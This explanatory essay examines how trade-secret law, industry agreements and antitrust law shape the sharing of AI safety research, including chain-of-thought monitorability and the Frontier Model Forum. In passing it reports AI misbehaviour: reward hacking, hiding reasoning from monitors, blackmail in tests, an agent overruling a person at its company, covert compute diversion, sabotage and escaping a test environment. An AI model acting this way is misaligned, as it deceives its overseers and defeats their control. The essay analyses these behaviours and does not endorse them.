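Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor can read it and flag signs of intended misbehaviour, such as a model writing "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in its task. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) urges developers to preserve the ability to monitor this reasoning. Its authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, writing in their own names, and researchers from government and non-profit institutes.

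They give two reasons why a model's written reasoning can be informative. A transformer can carry out only a limited number of steps internally, so for hard problems it has to use the written text as working memory. It also learned language from people, so by default it writes in a way people can understand. How a developer trains the model can weaken both reasons.

| Training choice | How it can make reasoning less informative | What an outsider would need to know |
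|---|---|---|
| Much more reinforcement learning on final answers | The text may drift away from ordinary language, because only the answer counts | How much of this training there was |
| Rewards or penalties for the reasoning itself | The model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but doesn't reflect how it decides | Whether any reward depended on the reasoning |
| Training answers to please people or a reward model | The same weights produce answers and reasoning, so the pressure can affect both | What the people and the reward model saw, and what they favoured |
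| A different model design | The model may do long reasoning in its activations and write none of it | How much it can work out without writing |

Suppose two models both write that they will fix a program properly. One developer never rewarded or penalised its model's reasoning, while the other penalised its model whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating. The statement is much better evidence of good intentions from the first model, but an outsider who sees only the text cannot tell how either model was trained.

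To help judge whether a model's reasoning can be monitored, an evaluator can change part of it and check whether the answer changes, or give the model a chance to misbehave and count how often a monitor notices. But outsiders need the full reasoning for these tests, and OpenAI showed users of o1 only a summary. A good score may also not apply to later versions of the model, because more training can change what the evaluator measured. Korbak and colleagues warn that future models may learn to hide their reasoning deliberately.

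Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results, methods and limitations in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They also recommend that developers document any decision to adopt a design that makes reasoning harder to monitor. These disclosures would reveal much less than the whole recipe. A developer could also state that no reward depended on the reasoning, which would reveal one fact about its training. Describing every source of indirect pressure on the reasoning would reveal far more, because it would mean disclosing the tasks, the reward models and the amount of training on each.

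*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests that developers may have to intervene in training to keep a model's reasoning readable, or else train a second model to translate it. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that an added training objective made reasoning more informative in several settings. The researchers do not yet know how well the gains survive further training, and they note that recent models can do more without written reasoning. A competitor could copy the objective from the paper, but to know whether the gains would last, it would also need to know what further training other models had gone through without losing them.

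### When a safety gain is also a commercial secret

In law, there is little point in separating safety techniques from the training recipe, because a safety technique can be a trade secret like any other valuable method. Techniques that make a model more reliable generally also make it easier to sell.

But sharing a safety technique can cost a developer more than the technique's own value. Suppose, hypothetically, that a lead in one technique is worth $5 million and the rest of the training recipe is worth $500 million. If the developer can explain the technique separately, sharing it costs at most $5 million. If the explanation also gives away a tenth of the recipe's value, the cost could reach $55 million. So even if every safety technique has commercial value, developers can lose much less by sharing the ones they can explain without revealing the rest of the recipe.

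Companies publish some techniques that save money. Anthropic published the system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, which reduces computing costs and unnecessary refusals. The company may benefit if competitors' models are safer, since a disaster involving one model could lead to restrictions on all models. But we can't infer from this example how many similar methods companies have kept private.

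The commercial cost of sharing also differs between techniques. Few customers choose a chatbot because it is better at refusing to help with nuclear weapons, so a developer loses little by helping competitors do the same. But many would pay more for an agent that follows instructions for a whole day without deleting the wrong files. The objection is therefore most convincing for alignment training, which is also one of the hardest techniques to separate from the recipe.

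Even there, a developer can wait until its lead has shrunk. Anthropic published *Teaching Claude Why* between five and six months after releasing Opus 4.5, the first model to use the full set of methods. Most 2026 estimates put followers four to eight months behind, so by the time of publication the methods may have lost much of their commercial value while still being useful to developers that had not found them.

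## What safety research is withheld and what that costs

Outsiders depend on insiders to learn about unpublished safety research. Current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have said that their companies keep some safety research internal, but they differ on how much and why.

### What employees have said

Calvin French-Owen, who left OpenAI in 2025, gave the broadest account. He wrote that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and that most of the work "isn't published", though this was an impression and he gave no counts. He thought OpenAI should release more of it. Willison (2025) notes in *Reflections on OpenAI* that French-Owen had been there just over a year, but the company grew so fast that this put him in the top 30 percent by length of service.

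Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, such as human extinction. He added that OpenAI does little research of this kind and that the unpublished work mostly concerns practical risks. His account is fairly consistent with French-Owen's, because French-Owen was describing all of the safety work and Gao a small part of it.

The 2025 blog post *On closed-door AI safety research* collects accounts that leave open whether OpenAI discourages publication. Gao had never met resistance to a paper on extreme risks, but admitted being unusually willing to ignore incentives. Steven Adler, a former employee, had met resistance on several projects. A former policy researcher found it increasingly hard to get approval, especially for a paper that described a problem without a solution. If this is common, the published literature makes safety problems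 look closer to solved than they are.

The accounts from Anthropic are more favourable. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, though it did not publish everything. Another researcher later said that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed a paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it. Both were anonymous and describing their own employer, which markets itself partly on safety. Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers shows that managers can delay publication, but not how many safety papers they have delayed.

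The post relies on seven insiders, five of them from OpenAI, whom its author found by searching online and asking around. This sample is enough to establish that unpublished safety work exists, but not what share of the total is unpublished or whether that share has grown.

The post recommends comparing the number of safety papers each company publishes with the number of its other papers over time, which would help a little. If a company's safety papers fell by half while its other papers held steady, outsiders would have reason to ask why. But its safety staff might have left or started publishing their results in blog posts and system cards. Outsiders can't calculate what share of its safety research a company withholds from a count of published papers alone, because they don't know how much is unpublished.

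A count would also miss what companies leave out of the papers they publish. In July 2026 Anthropic published a 14,000-word account of a simulation in which an AI agent, believing that its employer was hiding a serious safety risk, overruled a person at the company. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) found that the account did not mention that this person was a fictional version of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His name appeared only in the transcripts. Other researchers could use the study without that detail, but newspapers would probably have featured it prominently.

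### The dismissals and resignations of autumn 2026

In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable. The three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

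The fired researchers denied misconduct in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that they described their former colleagues as "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal at OpenAI a week earlier. OpenAI replied that the researchers had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns.

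The allegation concerns confidential information, which may not have included any safety techniques. But the dismissals could reduce sharing whichever side is right. One of the former OpenAI employees in the 2025 post said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally", which helps companies in the same city learn from one another. Researchers who fear for their jobs will probably say less to outsiders. OpenAI did not need a trade-secret lawsuit to have this effect, because an employer can dismiss someone for breaking confidentiality rules without proving that anything was a trade secret.

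The two best-known resignations of that autumn are weaker evidence about unpublished research. David Robinson, who led the writing of safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, complained that the company rushed from one launch to the next, leaving too little time for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). His complaint is indirect evidence that staff lack time to write up their work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, so he had little financial reason to exaggerate, but his complaint was about the race, not withheld research.

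Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish findings about AI's negative effects on the economy, according to Windows Central. The American Bazaar reports that Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher, left OpenAI frustrated by its hesitancy to publish critical research. Such findings could embarrass an AI company but would do little to help a competitor train a better model.

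### Why developers withhold research, and where the law comes in

A developer can have several reasons for withholding a piece of safety research. Trade-secret law directly affects only the first in this table.

| Motive | Example | Does trade-secret law affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | A method that stops a model cheating on programming tasks also makes it a better product | Yes, because publishing the method ends its protection |
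| Reputation | A paper describes a danger that the company cannot yet prevent | No |
| Legal caution | An alarming early result could become evidence in a lawsuit over harm | No, the risk comes from other laws |
| Misuse | A report explains how to get around a model's safeguards | No |
| Keeping material out of training data | A future model could learn the answers to a published test | No |
| Lack of time | Nobody writes up a series of small engineering improvements | No |

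*On closed-door AI safety research* describes how companies could gain commercially from withheld safety research. Corporate customers pay for reliability. A company might also expect stricter regulation and want to be the first to comply. Or it might save a discovery until the public cares more about safety and the announcement will earn it more praise. Waiting for more praise seems the least likely of these, since a competitor could publish the same discovery first.

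A reader of the post objected that customers would not pay a company to reduce the risk of human extinction, because everyone benefits whichever company they buy from. If so, a developer has no commercial reason to hide research on extreme risks, which is consistent with Gao's account. The author replied that extreme risks are hard to separate from problems customers would pay to avoid. A model that secretly diverts computing power to its own tasks may be a sign of catastrophic danger, but it also costs the customer money. Another reader said that scalable oversight, which means supervising models on work that people cannot easily check, also helps make models more capable and, as far as they could tell, is a large part of safety research at AI companies. Both replies are persuasive for methods that change how a model behaves, but much less so for studies that only demonstrate a danger.

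Concern for reputation better explains why companies withhold studies of that second kind. Anthropic received a lot of hostile coverage after reporting that Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail in tests, or contacted the authorities about a user's wrongdoing. One reader of the post still believed that Anthropic had presented contacting the authorities as a desirable feature, although its report had listed this among "concerning extremes". A company that saw this happen might well withhold its own results. The post suggests that a company might also hide a safeguard that works but costs too much to use, since critics would ask why the company wasn't using it.

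Withholding research can sometimes protect the public. Details of a successful attack on a model's safeguards would help criminals as long as the model is in use. The researcher Alex Turner has also warned of "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which a model learns from its training data that AI systems deceive people and becomes more likely to do so itself. Turner suggests that developers filter their training data, not that researchers stop publishing. Publishing an early finding could also cause a false alarm, but that risk justifies only a delay of weeks or months while the researchers check it.

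The post's author thinks that ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most unpublished safety research. If so, changing trade-secret law would leave most of it unpublished. But the research the law does affect may be unusually valuable. A safety method gains commercial value by working well in a real product, and competitors could use such methods soonest. A company that fears bad publicity can also use confidentiality as a respectable excuse, since outsiders cannot check its claim that a result is proprietary.

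### Crash data in the self-driving car industry

*My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines a similar problem among companies that develop self-driving cars, which rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what regulators require. In 2023 the researchers interviewed twelve people from twelve organisations, for 50 to 90 minutes each, about how they used such data and why they did not share it. Half worked in the traditional car industry and half for organisations that specialise in autonomous driving. The paper describes all twelve as company employees, although it lists one as a university professor.

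The interviewees agreed that sharing data would be useful. One complained that the San Francisco Bay Area was full of test cars collecting the same data over and over. They also thought companies could overcome the usual objections, for example by blurring faces to protect privacy. Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse not to share.

The greater obstacle was that sharing the data would reveal how a company works. One interviewee's team used a person lying on the ground as a sign of a serious cycling or motorcycling collision, because the rider would probably have fallen. A competitor that received the recordings the team selected could work out this rule. The way a company labels its data can also reveal the structure of its models, the sensors on an unreleased vehicle, or the situations where its software fails.

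The interviewees regarded road safety as a public good, but they considered their knowledge of how to achieve it company property. Acquiring that knowledge was expensive. One company had 600 to 700 people labelling data. One interviewee called data "the new gold" because the first company to solve a safety problem would be the first to reach the market.

Sandhaus and colleagues propose separating "safety-essential knowledge", which companies should share, from "competitive design insights", which they could keep private. For instance, companies might add dangerous situations to a shared simulator without revealing the software that handles them. But several interviewees said that identifying a safety problem often takes more work than solving it. If they are right, even a list of dangerous situations would give away much of a company's work, and the two kinds of knowledge would be hard to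 separate.

The study is small, and the researchers recruited people through personal contacts because companies' concern for their intellectual property made open recruitment difficult. People who agree to be interviewed are probably more open than their colleagues, so the industry may be more reluctant than the study suggests. The study includes only Western views, and the researchers could not check them by watching people at work.

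The closest equivalents of crash data in AI are records of incidents, failed safety tests and the tasks that developers use in training. These too can show where a model fails and how its developer is trying to fix it. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Such an investigation produces much the same kind of knowledge as a crash report.

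The comparison with self-driving cars is weaker for safety techniques that can be described in a paper. AI developers publish many of these and learn from one another's, whereas none of the interviewees reported using outside crash data to design vehicles. Self-driving car companies also have to demonstrate safety before deployment, so safety knowledge determines which of them can sell. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that language model developers do not face this requirement. Their commercial motive to withhold safety research should therefore be weaker for now, but it could grow if governments required proof of safety before release.

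### The costs and the claimed benefits

The most serious harm is that a company may release a model that a competitor's unpublished method would have made safer. Any advantage the most careful company gains by withholding such methods would protect the public only if it kept less careful companies out of the market. At present, those companies can release their models anyway.

Companies also waste money by repeating one another's work. Suppose four developers each spend $3 million to discover that the same training method fails. If the first had published its result, the other three could have saved $9 million in total or spent it on unanswered questions. Some repetition is useful because it checks the original finding, but researchers can do this properly only if they know what the first team did.

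Academics and independent researchers have to guess what companies are already doing. They may spend a year on a problem that a developer has privately solved. They may also avoid an obvious problem because they assume companies are working on it, when nobody is. The second mistake seems worse, because it leaves a gap that no one notices.

Secrecy may have some benefits besides preventing misuse. The post suggests that a company that cannot copy its competitors' methods has to build its own safety team, which will understand the methods better and may apply them more carefully. Money spent on that team also can't be spent on making models more capable. But this works only if regulators or customers insist on safety, because otherwise a company can do without the method.

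Withholding safety methods could also lead to visible but limited failures that increase public pressure for safer models. The post's example is from 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in an offensive episode. xAI might have avoided this with other companies' safety methods, but then the public would not have had the warning. This is a poor reason to withhold a method, because nobody can ensure that the resulting failures will be visible and harmless.

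### How the costs could be measured

The post does not estimate any of these costs, and calls for an economic analysis as well as the study of publication rates. Sandhaus and colleagues did not estimate how many crashes shared data would prevent. They cite an earlier finding that systems for detecting objects on the road can have an average recall of only 12.8 percent when their training data lacks unusual situations. This finding shows why rare examples are valuable, but it does not measure the harm caused by one company's refusal to share them.

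In one well-known case of withheld safety information, General Motors knew about a faulty ignition switch but took about ten years to recall the cars. The switch could shut off the engine and disable the airbags while the car was moving, and the company later paid compensation for 399 claims, including 124 deaths. Investigators could count the victims because the accidents could be traced to a single part. Their count measures the harm from hiding a defect from the public, though, not from keeping a solution from competitors.

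For a single unpublished technique, a rough estimate of the extra incidents at one competitor would be

extra incidents = N × (f₀ − f₁) × d × a

Here N is the number of tasks the competitor's model performs each month, f₀ is its rate of harmful failures without the technique, f₁ is the rate with it, d is the number of months secrecy delays the competitor, and a is the chance that it would have used the technique if it had known about it. As an invented example, suppose a model performs 10 million tasks a month and causes harm once in 100,000 tasks, or once in 500,000 with the technique. The technique would then reduce harmful incidents from 100 a month to 20. If secrecy delays the competitor by six months and it had a 50% chance of adopting the technique, the expected result is 240 additional incidents. The estimate is zero if the competitor would have ignored the technique or already had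 it.

An investigator would need lists of completed safety projects from several developers, including unpublished projects, to replace the invented numbers. The lists would have to show when each project finished, what it cost and, if it was unpublished, why the company withheld it. Comparing them would reveal duplicated work. The investigator could then ask outside researchers which of their own projects they would have dropped or changed if they had seen the lists. Finding f₁ would require testing the technique on the competitor's model, because a method that works with one company's training may not work with another's.

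The reasons for not publishing are the most important entries for judging the effect of trade-secret law, and the easiest to get wrong. Companies should record them when they decide not to publish, with researchers writing their reasons separately from the managers and lawyers who review their papers. If both groups usually cited lack of time, changing the law would achieve little. If the researchers wrote "makes us look bad" where the lawyers wrote "proprietary", the investigator would know how often confidentiality was used as an excuse.

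Outsiders could gather some evidence on whether withholding a safety technique delays safety improvements in competitors' models, without access to any company's records. When a developer publishes a technique after a delay, as Anthropic did with its training against blackmail and sabotage, outsiders could test competitors' models from before and after publication. A sharp improvement soon afterwards would suggest that the competitors had needed the information, and that earlier publication would have made their models safer sooner. Testers would need new scenarios, since competitors might have trained on the published ones, and several such cases to separate the effect of publication from the general improvement of models.

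## How competitors exchange safety information in private

A company that won't publish a safety method can still explain it to a competitor in private without losing trade-secret protection. The competitor first signs a confidentiality agreement, which defines the information and limits who may see it and what they may use it for.

Suppose developer A has found a way to stop its model from deleting files it should keep, and explains the method to developer B on the condition that B uses it only for safety. If B passes the method on, A can sue for breach of contract and for misappropriation. If one of B's engineers takes the method to a third company, A has no contract with that company but may still have a trade-secret claim against it.

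### Lemley's argument that protection encourages disclosure

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, argues that trade-secret law leads companies to disclose more, even though it seems to reward secrecy. One reason he gives is that companies without legal protection spend too much on hiding information. He cites *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant whose layout revealed a secret process. The court held that du Pont did not have to put a roof over the site at "enormous expense", because the law protected it against this kind of spying.

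Lemley also cites a study of Mexico and Brazil, where companies could not rely on courts to protect their secrets. Some hired relatives instead of better-qualified strangers, and some kept production in-house that an outside firm could have done more efficiently. Breakfast-cereal makers in the United States similarly run their own machine shops to hide new products for a few months. Lemley admits that this last example "can cut both ways", since the cereal makers could use trade-secret law and evidently didn't trust it.

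His other reason comes from a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. If someone offers to sell you an idea for $1 million, you can't judge the price until you hear the idea, but once you have heard it you no longer need to pay. A legal duty of confidence lets the seller explain the idea before being paid. The two sides could write a contract instead, but buyers often refuse to sign one before they know what it would stop them from using. Venture capitalists and Hollywood executives are notorious for this. Courts can sometimes infer a duty of confidence from the circumstances even if nobody signed anything.

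Most of Lemley's evidence concerns suppliers, employees and buyers, who, unlike competitors, need the information to do business with its owner. AI developers rarely sell safety methods to one another, so the price problem matters less than whether the company sharing a method gets anything in return. Trade-secret law makes sharing less risky, but a company still needs a reason to share. It might expect others to reciprocate, or worry that an accident with anyone's model would hurt the whole industry.

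Wang's results are also some evidence against Lemley's argument. Wang's method captures any benefit that a company gets from its peers' research, including what the peers choose to tell it. Peers' research in states that adopted the UTSA had a weaker effect. If this estimate is reliable, any extra confidential sharing that the UTSA encouraged was too small to make up for the leaks it prevented. But Lemley and Wang could both be right, because Lemley compares trade-secret law with having no such protection, whereas Wang compares the UTSA with older court-made rules.

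### What each side risks

A company that accepts a competitor's secret may later have trouble proving that it developed its own work independently. If its researchers were already close to the same method and finish it six months after a confidential briefing, the competitor can accuse them of using what they heard. xAI's suit against OpenAI failed partly because xAI could not show that OpenAI's engineers knew they were hearing a trade secret. A signed agreement would normally establish that knowledge, and the dispute would then be about whether the company used the secret or developed the method itself.

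The recipient can protect itself by keeping dated records of its earlier work and by letting only a few people attend the briefing. The agreement can also exclude anything the recipient already knew. But limiting attendance works against the purpose of sharing, because a cautious lawyer would exclude the people who train the models, who are best able to use a new alignment method.

A company that shares a safety method with a competitor has to trust the competitor's controls. It can't inspect the competitor's training runs, so it would struggle to detect a breach, and the competitor's staff may leave and take the method with them. The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If, hypothetically, each recipient independently had a 5 percent chance of leaking the method within a year, sharing it with five would carry about a 23 percent chance of at least one leak. A developer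 might therefore tell one competitor something it wouldn't tell five.

Sharing information widely could also weaken its legal protection. Information that all the main competitors know is no longer a trade secret, and it is unclear how a court would apply this rule if they all learned it under a promise of confidence. The company that shared the information would keep its contract claims against the recipients, but its claim against an outsider would be less certain.

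### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main permanent channel between frontier developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that began work in July 2023. That month, seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, these included sharing information about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Agreeing on the terms of a formal exchange took about 20 months, until March 2025.

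The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the members' experts and lawyers spent a year defining the agreement's scope and legal protections. Meanwhile, the Forum tried a simpler arrangement. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's safeguards), the Forum made sure the right researchers at other companies heard about them.

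The agreement covers three categories of information. In each, the recipient learns about a danger but usually has to find its own remedy.

| Category | Examples the Forum gives | What the recipient may still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks, misleading inputs, poisoned training data | A defence that works in its own model |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods, technical signs of an attack | Whether the same people have attacked it |
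| Capabilities of concern | Help with weapons of mass destruction, hacking, autonomous action by a model | Whether its own model can do the same, and how to limit it |

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use the information they receive, such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. One is generating artificial training data to correct a known safety gap. So if Anthropic reports a jailbreak, OpenAI may train its own model to resist it, but Anthropic doesn't have to explain how it trained Claude to resist it.

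The limits on use may be hard to enforce. Suppose one member sends another a set of chemistry questions that look dangerous but are mostly harmless. The recipient could use them to catch more real weapons requests, which the agreement permits. It could also use them to stop its model refusing legitimate chemists, which would improve the product. Both changes might come from the same training run, and the sender would see only the finished model.

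The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 members had exchanged information in the covered categories, ranging from collections of jailbreaks to "enhanced safety protocols". The Forum had also used this information to produce guidance on how models should answer questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and datasets for testing models' answers. It planned a trial with companies outside its membership and wanted to distribute tools too sensitive to publish.

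Three months later the Forum added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies. It named no model that had become safer and gave no count of the items exchanged, so outsiders can't tell how often members share information or whether one company supplies most of it. Publishing totals would make the exchange easier to judge without revealing any jailbreaks.

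Training methods for alignment are not one of the three categories. The phrase "enhanced safety protocols" might include some, but it could just as well mean procedures for handling dangerous requests. The Forum says it deliberately kept the scope narrow so that the exchange would involve the teams working on each risk and give them information they could act on. It also says companies stop sharing when they fear losing a competitive advantage or facing a penalty. Both reasons make sense for an agreement between direct competitors, but as a result members mostly exchange information they can describe without revealing their training recipes.

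This may still be very useful. In the study of self-driving cars, several interviewees said that identifying a safety problem often takes more work than solving it. That seems right for jailbreaks, since a company can start building a defence as soon as it sees the attack. It seems less true of a model that deceives its developer or sabotages the developer's work. Developers have known about those problems for years but lack a reliable way to prevent them.

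### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried another form of exchange, in which each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both published their findings in August.

The testers sent questions through the interface that ordinary software developers use, and each company relaxed some of the external safeguards that would otherwise have blocked the tests. Neither company needed the other's weights, training data or training methods, so the exercise exposed few trade secrets. A company that sells access to its model already lets competitors see how the model behaves. The main concession was letting a competitor test for dangerous behaviour with fewer filters.

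The tests found differences that each company could learn from. When OpenAI asked factual questions designed to provoke errors, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of them, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to go along with simulated requests for help with serious misuse, though o3 did well. A developer designs its tests around the failures it expects, so it may overlook a weakness that a competitor with different expectations might test for.

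Such tests don't show what causes a model's behavior. OpenAI could see that Claude declined more questions, but not which part of Anthropic's training caused this. Judging whether a model's reasoning is fit for monitoring would take much deeper access, which would involve real secrets.

The exercise also depended on goodwill, which was scarce. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude. WIRED reported that Anthropic accused OpenAI's staff of breaking its ban on using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. A contract can separate the two uses, but testing a model for safety and studying a competitor's strengths may involve much the same questions.

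### The cooperation of autumn 2026

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). He compared the cooperation to airlines helping one another with safety. Three days before the disclosure, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced systems.

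The most definite plan to come out of this is a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies had first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration.

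The new authority is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA by law, and a federal agency supervises it, but an AI developer could apparently ignore the new authority or leave it. The three companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

According to *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, the body would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the body should also test models itself, which might duplicate the work of CAISI, the government's testing centre.

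Incident-reporting rules could spread the most useful knowledge between companies, depending on how much technical detail they require and who can read the reports. A full report on why an agent broke out of its test environment would explain what the developer had tried and where it failed, and a competitor could learn from that as airlines learn from crash investigations. The competitor would learn very little from a report that gave only the date and severity.

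Outside evaluators are another possible route. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that frontier developers give them "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed to this at once and Sam Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators working inside several companies would see when one had solved a problem that the others still had. Confidentiality would stop them from explaining the solution, but with everyone's consent they could tell two companies that it would be worth talking. No one has announced such an arrangement, and evaluators who carried information between competitors would need clear rules.

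On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety.

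This promise is much vaguer than the 2023 one, which specified the kinds of information companies would exchange. A company can agree at such a meeting that everyone should test for sabotage without explaining how it reduced sabotage in its own model. The accord is also voluntary. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures.

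The accord does bring in two companies that the Forum lacks, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

| Company | Forum agreement | Planned standards body | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Member | Founder | Signed |
| Google | Member | Founder | Signed |
| OpenAI | Member | Founder | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Probably outside the first round of assessments | Signed |
| Amazon | Member | – | – |
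| Microsoft | Member | – | – |
| xAI | – | – | Signed |
| Nvidia | – | – | Signed |

xAI's absence from the Forum matters because the public knows of serious failures in its chatbot, and it might have more to gain from others' safety knowledge than a company such as Anthropic. It is also a company that has sued OpenAI over trade secrets, which can't make OpenAI keen to brief it. None of the three arrangements includes a Chinese developer, although most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese.

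### Where antitrust law sets a limit

Competitors who meet in private also have to worry about antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without looking at their effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing an agreement's harm to competition against any benefits to competition, such as better products.

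Courts normally judge exchanges of information between competitors under antitrust law's rule of reason. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court accepted that such exchanges can make a market more competitive. A court would look at what the companies told each other, how many competitors there were, and whether the information could help them coordinate prices or output. Frontier AI has few competitors, so companies in it need to take more care when they exchange information.

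Sharing a safety technique is usually easy to defend on these terms, because the company that receives it can sell a better model and remains free to compete on price, speed and everything else. The greater danger is that a researcher explaining an alignment method might also mention when the next model will be ready or how much computing power it will use, which competitors could use to coordinate their launches. Antitrust lawyers will therefore want to keep release plans out of the conversation, while the company's trade-secret lawyers will want to keep out the training recipe. Both concerns favor the kind of narrow exchange that the Forum adopted.

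An agreement to slow down is much harder to defend. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. Under the rule of reason, courts judge an agreement by its effect on competition, and members of an industry cannot justify suppressing competition by arguing that competition is dangerous.

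AI developers who agreed to delay their next models for six months might argue that the race leads companies to cut corners. That may well be true, but the argument closely resembles the engineers', and a court could answer that Congress has to decide whether to restrain the race. A developer that slows down by itself avoids this problem because the relevant part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. OpenAI did this on 28 September, when it halted the rollout of a model over safety concerns.

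Between these cases lie arrangements that combine a shared technique with a restraint.

| What the companies do | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Tell a competitor about a jailbreak | Low |
| Explain an alignment method without discussing release plans | Low, though higher if the group shuts out rivals who need it |
| Adopt a common safety test and decide separately how to act on the results | Moderate, depending on who writes the test |
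| Agree that nobody will release a model until it passes | High |
| Agree to limit how fast their models improve | Very high without government authority |

Amodei's proposal includes items from both ends of this table. He hopes that leading developers can agree, with help from the US government, on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Official encouragement alone would not make an agreement on those limits lawful. Developers could lawfully slow down if a statute required it, because they would be obeying the law instead of making a private agreement.

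The planned standards body would mostly cover the middle of the table. A common test could be an improvement, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would be writing rules for an industry they already lead. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that the body will raise barriers for competitors, especially open-weight developers. Such a developer might be unable to afford an accredited audit, or the test might require control over a model that the developer has already released for anyone to download.

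### Exemption or guidance

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) reports on a survey of antitrust experts about whether an agreement to slow or coordinate the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection or whether existing law is enough. Most of the experts opposed a formal exemption, and many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. The Chamber, a business lobby, quotes seven responses but gives no percentages, so the survey shows the range of opinion better than its exact balance.

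One expert warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another thought that *Professional Engineers* arguably bars the antitrust agencies from weighing safety against lost competition, and feared that doing so would bring every other social goal into antitrust cases. At least one expert was open to an antitrust exemption, because explicit coordination without clear rules could lead down a slippery slope.

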